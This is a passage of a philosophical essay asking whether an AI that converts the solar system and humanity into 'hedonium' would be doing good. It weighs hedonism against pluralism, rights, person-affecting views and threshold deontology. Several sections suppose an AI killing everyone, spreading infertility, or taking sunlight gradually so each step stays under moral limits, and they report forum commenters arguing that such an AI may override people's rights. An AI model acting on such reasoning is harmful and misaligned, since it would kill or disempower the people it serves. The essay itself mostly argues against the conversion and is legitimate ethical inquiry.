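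Status quo bias does not explain all of his own data. It predicts that people will stay where they are, yet 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave a familiar life for an unknown one. The most obvious reason to leave is that the unknown life was real, though some may have chosen it out of curiosity. The groups were also small, and this group's result differed from the Monaco group's by only one student.

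Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argued that De Brigard's scenarios were biased too, and tried to build a less biased one. He first removed irrelevant worries from Nozick's version, and refusals fell by 16 percentage points. They fell another 12 points when participants chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither option was the status quo. Overall, refusals fell from 84 per cent to about 44.

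Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Roughly half of the participants were willing to take the experience pill, compared with 29 per cent who accepted the machine, and most would take the functioning pill. So people's reluctance to accept Nozick's offer seems to be partly about the tanks and electrodes.

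Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that the standard argument fails for two reasons. Most people do not choose reality when the scenario is designed to remove biases, and when people do choose it, its intrinsic value is not the best explanation. I think the first point weakens Nozick's argument more than it weakens pluralism, because pluralists never needed a majority to choose reality. Even in that scenario, 44 per cent chose reality for a stranger, which is a lot of people.

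*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) takes a different comparison from Roger Crisp, between two lives. Nobody has to leave one for the other, so the comparison doesn't involve a status quo. Life A is full of knowledge, friendship, love and pleasure. Life B feels exactly the same from beginning to end, so it contains just as much pleasure, but a supercomputer simulates all of it. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us think that A is better.

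This is better evidence against hedonism than any refusal to plug in, but it doesn't show how much better A is. B offers no extra pleasure, so even a tiny value for friendship would be enough to make A preferable. Hedonium does offer extra pleasure, and so much of it that it could far outweigh a value that small. To argue against hedonium, the pluralist has to show that the other goods matter a great deal.

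### Haydn and the oyster

J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century, argued that an "oyster-like" life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, would be better than an excellent life if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant but saw no reason to think their repugnance was justified.

Crisp turned the comparison into a choice in his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, travel, enjoy himself and die at 77. Or you can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like. Suppose that Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a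 year and the oyster a thousandth of a unit. After 7.7 million years, the oyster's total pleasure would overtake Haydn's. Most people would still choose Haydn, even if the oyster lived for eight million years.

Hedonium is not much like an oyster, so this objection needs some care. If the angel offered endless ecstasy instead of a warm bath, I expect more people would hesitate. The example counts most directly against the mildly contented minds that Trammell's reasoning might favour. McTaggart's argument needs only the premise that small amounts of value add up without limit, so a pluralist who adds up value in the same way faces the same problem.

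Hedonists can reply, as Mill did, that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. On a strong reading of this view, no amount of the oyster's pleasure outweighs Haydn's. A hedonist who accepts this should want the AI to fill the solar system with the pleasure of composing rather than that of a warm bath, and the pleasure of composing may require a mind that can follow a symphony. The best hedonium might then contain much of what the pluralist wanted. But an AI could perhaps supply the feeling of composing without any music being written, so the experience machine objection would still apply.

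### When one missing part spoils the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the forum debate about AI and value, describes an exchange with the futurist Greg Stock in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and that real science would be unable to compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He does not think discovery has value apart from anyone's experience, just as he sees no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room. His intuition is that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He also cares whether people reach their happiness by their own efforts or because a hidden manipulator arranged it.

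If value needs both parts, taking away one of them can remove nearly all the value. Yudkowsky later made a general version of this argument, with the slogan that value is fragile. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Another mind has every feeling that people enjoy but does not care what the feelings are about, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover when it has found nobody. A third makes real discoveries but feels nothing. Simple hedonium combines the first two failures. He says in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would lose most of the future's expected value.

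These illustrations persuade people who already share the reaction, but some of Yudkowsky's own readers did not share it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the best possible experience repeating forever need not accept any of the premises here.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make the idea more precise. They ask how hard it is to reach a future nearly as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, instead of their sum. In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is a half, but the future's expected value is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034.

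Suppose hedonium scores 1 for happiness and 0.1 for each of four other goods, while a good but imperfect civilisation scores 0.8 on all five. Averaging the scores gives hedonium 0.28 and the civilisation 0.8. Multiplying them gives hedonium 0.0001 and the civilisation 0.33, which is more than three thousand times as high. Two pluralists can therefore agree on the list of goods and on hedonium's score for each, yet disagree about whether hedonium is a fair second best or close to worthless.

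The model caps happiness at 1. A hedonist can object that this excludes from the start the quantities of pleasure her argument depends on, which are far beyond anything in human lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know which theory of well-being is right. They point out that a future of "happiness machines", blissful but without meaningful autonomy or growth, could lose nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives could be a tremendous waste.

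Their argument also has an awkward consequence for pluralists. On some views, each region of space contributes its own share of value regardless of what happens elsewhere, at least on a large enough scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on any such view, one arrangement of matter yields the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. For a pluralist, that arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history rather than a pleasant feeling, but repeating it would still be tiling. A pluralist who objects to repetition as such has to deny that each region's value is independent of the others.

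### Pleasure without lives

When people imagine a universe full of simulated happiness, they usually picture something like human lives in a virtual world, with friends, plans and works of art. Some forum writers object that total hedonists aren't entitled to assume this. At present, the only way to make more pleasure is to improve or create the lives of animals and people. With better technology, an AI could produce pleasure without creating anything that deserves to be called a life.

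An AI making hedonium might simulate a man at the moment when his girlfriend agrees to marry him and run that moment in a loop, because simulating the years that led up to it would use energy and add little pleasure. It might also isolate its minds from one another. A hundred people who all interact form 4,950 pairs, and each person has to keep track of 99 others, whereas a hundred solitary castaways each need to represent only some trees and rocks. If solitary minds can be just as happy, simulating the castaways is more efficient. The most pleasure per unit of computation might even come from an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from the same marigold for ever.

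Hedonists could reply that this will not happen, because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness may require beliefs, plans and a sense of time. That may be so, but anyone who needs this reply, and who would give up on maximising pleasure if butterflies turned out to produce the most pleasure from the available resources, does not think that pleasure is what fundamentally matters. They are like someone who supports economic growth because it makes people better off, and who would choose welfare over growth if the two conflicted.

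Hedonists could instead count only pleasure that belongs to something like a life. This would preserve the attractive picture, but they would then have to explain why the surrounding life makes a difference, and their explanation will probably look like an appeal to a second good. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of simple animals such as butterflies, which most hedonists want to count and a consistent hedonist does count.

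### Does the trillionth copy add anything?

An AI that had found the most pleasant possible experience would make as many copies of it as it could. Whether that is worth doing depends in part on how many experiences the copies have. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. According to *Duplication*, there are two indistinguishable experiences. According to *Unification*, there is one experience with two physical bases. If Unification is true, a solar system of perfectly identical hedonium contains only one blissful experience, and the copies after the first add no pleasure.

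Bostrom argues for Duplication by imagining that someone copies a brain in agony. Unification implies that the copy adds no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. He finds this implausible, and most people will agree. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could change which experiences exist, and that torture would add no pain to the world.

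In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Bruno (2008) dismissed this last step as "wishful thinking". The complaint is partly fair, since terrible moral consequences do not make a theory of mind false. But Bostrom has another argument that does not depend on ethics. In an infinite universe, every instrument has some observers who misread it. We can trust a measurement of the temperature of space only because observers who get the right answer far outnumber those who get a wrong one. If Unification were true, each possible reading would count only once, and this difference in numbers would disappear.

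If Duplication is true, the copies contain as much pleasure as the hedonist says. A pluralist can accept that and still deny that each new copy adds as much *value* as the one before. Let v be the value of the first experience, and let each further copy be worth r times as much as the previous one. Then n copies are worth

V(n) = v(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose the first copy is worth v and each later copy is worth r times the one before. For the hedonist r is 1, so n copies are worth nv. If r is less than 1, the total can't exceed v/(1 − r), however large n is. If each copy is worth just a millionth less than the one before, the 2 × 10^25 brain-equivalents that the Sun could power would be worth no more than a million distinct ones. The AI would then gain almost nothing by converting more than one planet, or even one building.

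Moorhouse and MacAskill list this among the ways a future that seems wonderful could fail. If diversity matters, a future of identical lives, each as good as a life can be, might lose almost all of its value. Using this idea against hedonium raises three difficulties, and I doubt pluralists have answered all of them.

Pain raises the most serious objection to discounting repeated experiences. If the trillionth identical bliss is worth almost nothing, the trillionth identical torture should be almost harmless, and hardly anyone believes that. Discounting only pleasure has strange results. Suppose a life contains 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, and the pleasure in each copy counts 0.999 times as much as in the one before. The total pleasure can never exceed 100,000 units, while each copy adds a full unit of pain, so 200,000 copies of this nearly perfect life would be worse than nothing.

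An AI could also evade the discount easily by varying small details. Eighty-five yes-or-no details, such as the colours of some spots on the butterfly's wings, allow about 4 × 10^25 combinations, enough to make every mind powered by the Sun different. These differences would satisfy nobody who cares about diversity, so the discount has to depend on how similar experiences are in ways that matter. No one has a measure of this, and a careless one would also discount human lives, which are much alike. In an infinite universe, every human life already has exact copies elsewhere, so the discount would make our own lives as worthless as the hedonium unless it applied only within some region or civilisation.

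### Explaining the intuitions away

So far the case against hedonium rests on intuitions about machines, oysters and loops, and hedonists have explanations for why we would have these intuitions even if pleasure were the only good. One explanation is status quo bias. Another is that we imagine being bored by endless repetition, but a mind that does not remember the last round, or never tires of it, would not suffer from it. A third is that knowledge and friendship nearly always bring pleasure or prevent misery in ordinary life, so we learn to care about them for their own sake. We then continue to care about them in thought experiments where they no longer make anyone happier.

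The point about boredom seems right to me. No one in the hedonium minds the repetition, so if it is bad, it must be because of what is missing. The explanation from habit is more ambitious, and similar reasoning could count against pleasure too. Natural selection explains why pleasure strikes us as good, since animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants. A hedonist who uses origins to discredit the value of friendship needs to say why the same argument doesn't discredit the value of pleasure. The usual answer is Rawlette's claim that we observe pleasure's goodness directly. The argument then depends on that claim, and the explanation from habit adds little to it.

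Pummer's own challenge to pluralism relies on *lopsided* lives, which are very rich in some goods and very poor in others, and does not try to discredit any intuition. One example is a life of unrelieved pain that contains a great deal of knowledge, friendship and achievement. It seems that such a life can be only so good for the person who lives it, however much knowledge we add. Hedonism already implies this, but pluralists need the further claim that once a life without pleasure contains a certain amount of pain, its value can't rise above some limit.

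Suppose two lives contain no pleasure. One contains exactly P, and the other contains a tiny drop less pain. Both then gain the same enormous quantity of knowledge and friendship. If the limit applies only from P upwards, the second life can become as good as you like while the first stays below the limit, all because of one drop of pain. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* and finds it very hard to believe. He also doubts that calling P vague helps. On one leading theory of vagueness there is an exact threshold that we can't know, and on another some threshold definitely exists, though no particular one is definitely it. If pluralists also require a minimum of pleasure, or require each good to come with some pleasure of its own, the same sudden jump occurs at the new threshold.

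The model that multiplies goods together has a version of the same problem if the factors have no upper limit. On this model, a life with no pleasure is worth nothing, whatever else it contains, but a life with a thousandth of a unit of pleasure and a billion units of knowledge is worth a million.

Pummer's argument concerns too little pleasure, but it can be adapted to hedonium, which is lopsided in the opposite direction. Suppose a pluralist says that the value of bliss without understanding or love can never exceed some limit, while bliss with enough of both can be worth any amount. Imagine a series of blissful minds, each with slightly more understanding and love than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a slight increase in understanding and love makes an unlimited difference to how much the bliss can be worth.

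Pluralists can avoid this by setting no limits and adding all the goods together. But by the hedonist's figure, hedonium would contain 10^15 times as much pleasure as a civilisation of biological humans. Even if pleasure made up only a billionth of the value of a good human life, hedonium would be worth a million times as much as that civilisation. On this view, hedonium would be worse only than a future that used the Sun's energy on a similar scale, such as one with vast numbers of digital people who had knowledge and friendships as well as pleasure.

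The other option is to limit how much pleasure can contribute, whatever other goods accompany it. A tiny amount of another good then no longer makes a large difference. But this implies that, beyond a certain point, it hardly matters whether people who already have everything else become happier. I think many pluralists would accept that, though they would face the problem of the copied torture again unless they treated pain differently.

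### How bad the pluralist should think it is

Pluralists can think hedonium is good but far below the best, nearly worthless, or bad in itself, depending on how they add, multiply or limit goods. One argument for the last verdict comes from *critical-level* views, on which a life adds value only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some positive amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on such a view, a future of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value. If the critical level is 10 units of welfare and each blissful mind runs for a second and accumulates 2, each one counts as −8, so every mind the AI adds makes the solar system worse. Someone might also think it is bad to create a mind that can do nothing except enjoy itself. That judgment has less support, since few people think it is bad that contented oysters exist.

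Whether these verdicts make the conversion a catastrophe depends on what it is compared with. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to extinction without any valuable successor and 1 to the best feasible future. The table applies their scale to the solar system alone and leaves out any harm done during the conversion. The negative figure and all the figures between 0 and 1 are invented.

| Value of hedonium | Compared with an empty solar system (0) | Compared with today's world continuing (0.001) | Compared with humanity's expected future (0.2) | Compared with the best feasible future (1) |
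|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but far below the best (0.05) | Better | Fifty times as good | Loses 75% | Loses 95% |
| Nearly worthless (0.00001) | Hardly different | Loses 99% | Loses nearly everything | Loses nearly everything |
| Bad in itself (−0.1) | Worse | Worse than losing everything | Worse than losing everything | Worse than losing everything |

In the first row, the loss of 75 per cent of expected value falls between Greaves's two thresholds. A pluralist who accepts that row should prefer a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction to guaranteed hedonium, because the gamble has the higher expected value, 0.1. In the second row, hedonium is a catastrophe relative to every baseline except the empty solar system, and in the third row it is a catastrophe relative to all of them.

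A low score on this scale does not have to mean that a future is barren. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of our own world with all its harm and pain removed, which might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A pluralist who puts hedonium at 0.00001 may believe that it contains nothing worth having, or that it is good but the alternatives are vastly better. Whether she thinks hedonium is better than today's world also depends on how good today's world is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering in animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If that suffering makes the present world worse than nothing, even nearly worthless hedonium would be better than letting that world continue.

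## The case from killing, rights and who is harmed

Even if the solar system would be better as hedonium, an AI that converted it would kill some eight billion people who had not harmed the AI or agreed to die. A critic can object that nobody may treat people that way, whatever the outcome, and that nobody would be better off afterwards.

### Limits on what may be done to people

Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things no person or group may do to them. He understood these rights as *side constraints*, which rule out certain ways of pursuing any goal, rather than as goals to be achieved as fully as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of a bystander who can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing an uninvolved fourth person. If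 the goal is to minimize murders, the bystander should kill the fourth person. If the right not to be murdered is a side constraint, the bystander must not, even though three people will die instead of one.

An AI with the goal of minimising murder might exterminate humanity. People commit very roughly 450,000 murders a year. At that rate, if humanity survived for more than about 18,000 years, it would commit more murders than the AI would by killing everyone now. A side constraint against murder forbids it whatever the results, so it blocks both this reasoning and the hedonist's.

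Some philosophers find it paradoxical that side constraints forbid a murder that would prevent three others, since if murder is so bad, it seems better to have fewer murders. Hedonium doesn't raise this difficulty, because failing to create it wouldn't violate its rights. The defender of constraints only has to say that one may not murder people to produce a benefit, which is much easier to believe than that one may not murder to prevent more murders.

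Nozick's main argument for side constraints starts from John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism. A woman may sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache. According to Rawls, utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, so that one person's pain is worthwhile if someone else gains more. Rawls objected that this ignores the *separateness of persons*. The woman who suffers at the dentist is the same woman who escapes the toothache, but if an AI kills her to make hedonium, she gets nothing in return. Nozick added that there is no "social entity" that makes a sacrifice for its own good. There are only individual people, and the AI would be using some of them for the benefit of something else.

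*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) cites a stronger claim by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, that whatever is good must be good for someone. The sum of what is good for you and what is good for me need not be good for anybody. Each blissful mind would have only its own pleasure, so if Korsgaard is right, the hedonist's total is not a very large good for rights to outweigh.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilitarians can answer this without believing in a social entity. They can hold that it is rational to increase benefits and reduce costs no matter whom they affect, and that the woman at the dentist is just the special case in which they all affect one person. Rawlette's view that a person is only a continuity among experiences supports this answer. The separateness of persons is therefore a point on which the two sides disagree, and it doesn't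 settle which of them is right.

Rejecting the utilitarian's sum also doesn't by itself show that the killing is wrong. The woman might have no duty to die for the hedonium, and the AI might still do nothing wrong by killing her. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) starts from a person's freedom not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, and argues that others may not suppress her exercise of that freedom, even for the overall good. This is plausible, since permission to stay alive would be worth little if anyone with a good enough cause could override it.

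Nozick sometimes considered a weaker kind of right, which allows others to interfere with a person without her consent if they compensate her fully. Even this right would forbid the conversion, because the AI cannot compensate the dead.

### Hedonium as the utility monster

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the same book, Nozick imagines "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than their victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone be sacrificed "in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought unacceptable. Hedonium would be almost exactly such a monster, since it would turn the energy that sustains us into far more pleasure than we do.

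Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine Nozick's utility monster, because for one being to outweigh billions of people, its life would have to be billions of times as good as ours. Hedonium largely avoids this problem, because the AI could make an enormous number of minds, each with a pleasure we can imagine.

In another respect, hedonium has a weaker claim than the monster. The monster already exists and goes hungry if nobody feeds it, whereas if the AI leaves us alone, there is no hedonium to go hungry.

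This difference also weakens a reply by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, he suggests that our intuitions may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering. Many people would then think it right to give up a great deal to relieve it. That may show that something other than the monster's efficiency at turning resources into well-being repels us. But hedonium that doesn't exist yet isn't suffering, so sympathy for a suffering monster gives the AI no reason to create hedonium.

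The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* argues that we already treat other animals as a utility monster would. Nobody deciding whether to build a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley. If we think this is acceptable, it is hard to see why an AI should not treat us the same way. One can avoid this conclusion by accepting that we should treat squirrels better, and Nozick himself thought that the extra pleasure Americans get from eating animals does not justify killing them.

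Another argument is that people have a status that squirrels lack. Nozick discusses a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", under which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. He links people's special status to capacities such as reasoning, moral choice and living by a plan of one's own. Simple hedonium has none of these, so under this position it would count as an animal, and no amount of its bliss could justify killing a person. Nozick thought the position gave animals too little protection. He also wondered whether one might inflict slight discomfort on a person to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. If so, the protection of people is not absolute.

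### Worse for billions and better for nobody

A person-affecting view supports a different objection, which does not mention rights:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone, and better only if it is better for someone.
2. Everyone alive when the AI acts loses the rest of their life, and for most people this is worse than living on.
3. The hedonium's subjects exist only because the AI creates them. If it had not, they would not have been worse off, because there would have been no such subjects. So the conversion is not better for them.
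4. People who would have been born later never exist, so the conversion is not worse for them either.

The conversion is therefore worse for billions of people and better only for those whose remaining lives would have been worse than death. The amount of pleasure in the hedonium doesn't change this, because none of it goes to anyone who would have existed without the conversion.

A hedonist will attack step 3. Parents sometimes say that their happy child is lucky to have been born, and if existence can be a benefit, hedonium receives an immense one. The defender can reply that something benefits a subject only if the subject fares better than it otherwise would have, and a subject who would not have existed would not have fared at all.

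That reply leads to what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a government must choose between conserving its natural resources and using them up. Its choice affects when people meet and have children, so after two centuries the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. If the government uses up the resources, the people who live later have worse lives than the people who would have lived under conservation. But conservation would not have been better for them, since they would never have been born. The person-affecting view therefore implies that using up the resources is no worse as far as these later people are concerned.

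The same reasoning has extreme results when an AI decides what kind of minds to create. If it makes barely contented minds instead of ecstatic ones, it has made nothing worse for anyone, because the ecstatic minds would have been different subjects. It could even fill an empty solar system with dolorium, and by step 3 this would be no worse for the tortured minds than never existing, a conclusion hardly anyone can accept.

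The usual fix is an *asymmetry*, on which the misery of a new life counts against creating it but its happiness does not count in favour. On this view, creating dolorium is bad, but there is still no reason to create hedonium. The asymmetry also applies to future people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to condemn humanity's destruction. Some future people will have miserable lives, which count against letting humanity continue, while the happy lives don't count in favour of it. The only remaining objection to extinction is then that people now alive would die.

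An AI could avoid most of those deaths by waiting. A participant in a forum debate about utilitarian AI pointed out that a machine penalised for killing might spread infertility and let humanity die out within a few generations. People who wanted children would be harmed, but everyone would live out their lives, so the person-affecting objection would be weaker. Anyone still horrified by the result must care about something besides harm to people now alive.

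There is also a way around step 3. Suppose the AI first turns Mercury into hedonium, harming nobody. That hedonium now exists and can benefit from what happens next. If it is one vast mind that would feel more with more energy, then giving it our share of the sunlight makes an existing subject better off, and the hedonium fully matches Nozick's utility monster. If it is a collection of small minds that are already as happy as they can be, extra energy mostly goes to creating new ones, and the original argument still applies. A person-affecting theorist who adds up gains and losses among existing subjects would therefore have to know how many minds the hedonium contains. A side constraint against killing applies equally in both cases.

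### Emma and the shockwave

A short story on LessWrong is narrated by Emma, who is six and a half. Scientists have seen the stars blink out as a hedonium shockwave approaches, and it will reach Earth in ten days. Emma thinks this means everyone will be happy forever, including the animals, the flowers, the ground and her cat River. She looks forward to sweets for dinner and becoming a princess who trains Pokémon. When she tells her mother this, her mother presses her forehead against Emma's for a long time and says nothing.

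Emma's list contains the mistake. The AI could not make the ground happy by turning it into happiness, because the ground is not someone who can enjoy it. Likewise, if the AI used Emma's atoms to build happy minds with none of her memories or wishes, she would not be happy. If it instead changed her into a blissful Emma, and she survived the change, she would get what she hopes for. If the pleasure were equal in both cases, a total hedonist would see no difference between them, but on a person-affecting view the first would greatly harm Emma and the second might greatly benefit her.

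Readers of the story disagreed about which of these would happen. One welcomed the shockwave and thought the sad part was the parents' distress. Another described people being torn apart for raw material and replaced by something like a very happy god or happy algae. The first reader found this much more bittersweet, but still preferred it because there is so much intense suffering on Earth. After this correction, the reader could keep the same verdict only by basing it on the suffering that would stop instead of on what Emma would gain.

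Another reader compared the AI to a parent who makes a child do something for the child's own good. The comparison might justify changing Emma against her will, though Nozick would have objected, because he wanted rights to protect people's choices even when interference would benefit them. But it can't justify destroying her, because a parent who killed one child to have a happier one wouldn't be acting for the first child's good.

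The most direct argument about rights in the discussion came from a commenter who thought a universe of optimised experience was clearly better than one of people with wonderful lives, but still opposed converting anyone by force. The commenter argued that this would violate people's property rights, and that you don't get to decide what happens to other people's things even if you would put them to better use.

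A critic replied that property rights are surely a rule of thumb. Respecting them usually leads to more well-being and less suffering, so an agent that could produce well-being directly should skip the rule. The critic asked what would make property rights important enough to justify additional suffering if they were more than this, and gave the example of an incurably ill pet, whose owner may have it put down without its consent. The critic also argued that evolution programmed living things to resist their own destruction and to reproduce even when they suffer terribly. Nobody agreed to that programming, so in the critic's view leaving people alone only preserves what nature has forced on them.

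The pet example is weak because death is good for the pet, whereas most people would lose a life they want. The argument from evolution would justify overriding anyone's refusal of anything, since nobody chooses the origins of their desires. The critic is right, though, that someone who treats property rights as basic needs to explain why they matter so much. "Property" is also an odd name for the right at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick does not mention self-ownership when he first argues for side constraints, and the right not to be killed is easier to defend than a right to own planets. If the objection depended on ownership, it would cover very little of the solar system, because nobody owns Jupiter and Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light.

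The critic later offered a compromise in which beings now alive could choose for themselves, but the AI would convert any beings created afterwards into hedonium. This respects the autonomy of everyone alive when the rule begins, but it doesn't protect a child born the next day, who would have the same wish to live and the same claim against being killed.

### Killing everyone to replace them

*Negative utilitarianism* is the theory that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. In 1958 R. N. Smart observed that it seems to require painlessly killing the whole human race, since the dead do not suffer. Philosophers have long used this argument against the theory, and many utilitarians who count happiness as well as suffering regard it as a reason to prefer their own. Knutsson (2017) argued that they cannot claim this advantage, in a paper published in the journal Inquiry as *The world destruction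 argument* (2019).

Simon Knutsson describes two cases. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the world contains no suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total. In both cases, the increase in total well-being may be slight. Ordinary utilitarianism adds up well-being without regard to whose it is, so it implies that the killing would be right. Dale Jamieson called this the Replacement Argument in 1984, but philosophers then largely ignored it.

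The hedonium scenario is Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth with an enormous gain. The size of that gain can obscure what his cases show, which is that utilitarianism implies that the killer should go ahead even if the present population would enjoy 1,000,000 units of well-being and their replacements 1,000,001. A utilitarian who accepts the hedonium case because so much is at stake therefore has to explain why she would also accept the killing for one extra unit.

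Knutsson concludes that the argument counts against ordinary utilitarianism at least as much as the corresponding argument counts against negative utilitarianism. He does not claim that it refutes ordinary utilitarianism. He also thinks that killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is generally less objectionable than killing to create happy beings. He doubts that positive well-being exists, which makes it easier for him to dismiss what the replacements would gain. But the judgment about killing does not depend on that doubt, because someone who values happiness highly can still think it is worse to kill to create happiness than to kill in defence of others.

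Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would never be best in practice. An agent who tried would make enemies and might fail, and its choice would be some evidence that similar agents elsewhere were killing for goals it hates. Knutsson himself thinks that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by utilitarian standards, since a mistake could lose vast amounts of well-being or create vast suffering. These are good reasons for humans not to build such a machine, but they give much less reason for restraint to a superintelligence that is already in control and can be confident of success. The forum thread *how do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought* raises a similar case, in which a leader is powerful enough to ignore the wishes of everyone who disagrees.

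Rawlette's advice to follow general rules is a form of *indirect utilitarianism*, which offers a different defence. On this view, a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider mass murder. Knutsson answers that the killing could still be right even if a person with the best habits would not do it. He also thinks that if so much well-being depended on killing everyone, it would probably be best for at least someone to be prepared to do it. The defence is even weaker for a superintelligence. People need firm rules partly because they miscalculate and favour themselves, and because others distrust those who are willing to kill. A machine that calculates well and will leave no survivors has fewer of these reasons to follow such rules. The utilitarian also cannot object that murder makes other people afraid, because an AI that killed everyone at once and without warning would give nobody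 time to fear it.

Singer once had an answer that did not depend on practical obstacles. In *Practical Ethics*, which he wrote as a preference utilitarian, he argued that an animal with no sense of its own future may be *replaceable*, so that creating another equally happy animal makes up for painlessly killing it. People are different because killing them thwarts their plans and wishes for the future. New people would bring new wishes, but Singer suggested treating each wish as a debt, so that satisfying it only cancels the debt. On that view, creating and satisfying new wishes, however many, would not make up for thwarting ours.

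This would condemn the hedonium scenario, but it would also condemn creating people. Every human life leaves some wishes unsatisfied, so every life would have negative value overall and it would be better to create no one. Singer saw this difficulty and looked for other ways to describe the value of a life. After he became a hedonist, he could no longer give the original answer, because hedonium would more than replace the pleasure the victims would have had.

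The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö comes close in a newspaper article that Knutsson translates. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot", and asks why we should not step down in favour of beings who can live far better lives. But stepping down is voluntary, and Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. Even if we ought to step down, that would not justify an AI in killing us.

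Tännsjö accepts that a doctor ought to kill one patient to save five, if there are no bad side effects. He attributes contrary intuitions to an evolved reluctance to kill at close quarters using physical force. That explanation fits the doctor's case better than the AI's. The AI could kill everyone painlessly from a distance, without physical force, and most people would presumably still be appalled.

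### When enough is at stake

Few people think rights are absolute. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a city, many would reluctantly allow it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes *threshold deontology* as the view that moral obligations of this kind have strong force without being absolute. Nozick left room for such a view in a footnote about avoiding "catastrophic moral horror". According to the summary of *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Showing that rights hold against the general good to some extent does not show that they hold however large that good becomes.

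Hedonium could pass even very high thresholds for overriding a right. Suppose that a right gives way once the gain is a million times the victims' loss. By one estimate, hedonium powered by the whole Sun would make up for humanity's lost years in half a microsecond, if pleasure is what counts. It would then pass the threshold in about half a second. It would pass a threshold of a billion in eight minutes, and a threshold of a trillion in six days. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a threshold would have to be around 3 × 10^23 to hold for that long. Nobody has proposed a threshold that high for reasons independent of cases like this.

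One could resist this by returning to absolute constraints. *Absolutist AI* (2023) models them by giving duties infinitely more weight than value, so that value only breaks ties between acts that satisfy the duties equally well. No amount of pleasure could then justify a killing. But absolutism is hard to apply to risky acts. If it forbids only acts certain to kill, an AI may take terrible chances with people's lives. If it forbids any act that might kill, the AI may do almost nothing, since even delivering medicine by lorry carries some risk.

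The writer Julian Sanchez thinks an absolute constraint is more coherent than one with a threshold. If morality is about how I treat each separate person rather than what happens overall, it is hard to explain why the overall total should matter once it is large enough. A defender of thresholds can reply that both always matter, but that how I treat each person usually outweighs the total. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that nobody may balance one person's life against benefits to others.

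Accepting only small trade-offs does not solve the problem either. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) examines principles that let one person lose a little so that many others can each gain more. Applying such a principle repeatedly to the same person eventually imposes a severe sacrifice on her. If her welfare is 50 and each step lowers it by 1, fifty acceptable steps reduce it to zero. The paper suggests limiting the range of welfare within which the principle applies, for instance so that it cannot push anyone below a certain level. An AI that took humanity's sunlight a little at a time would need a limit like this, because each step could be too small to look like a massacre.

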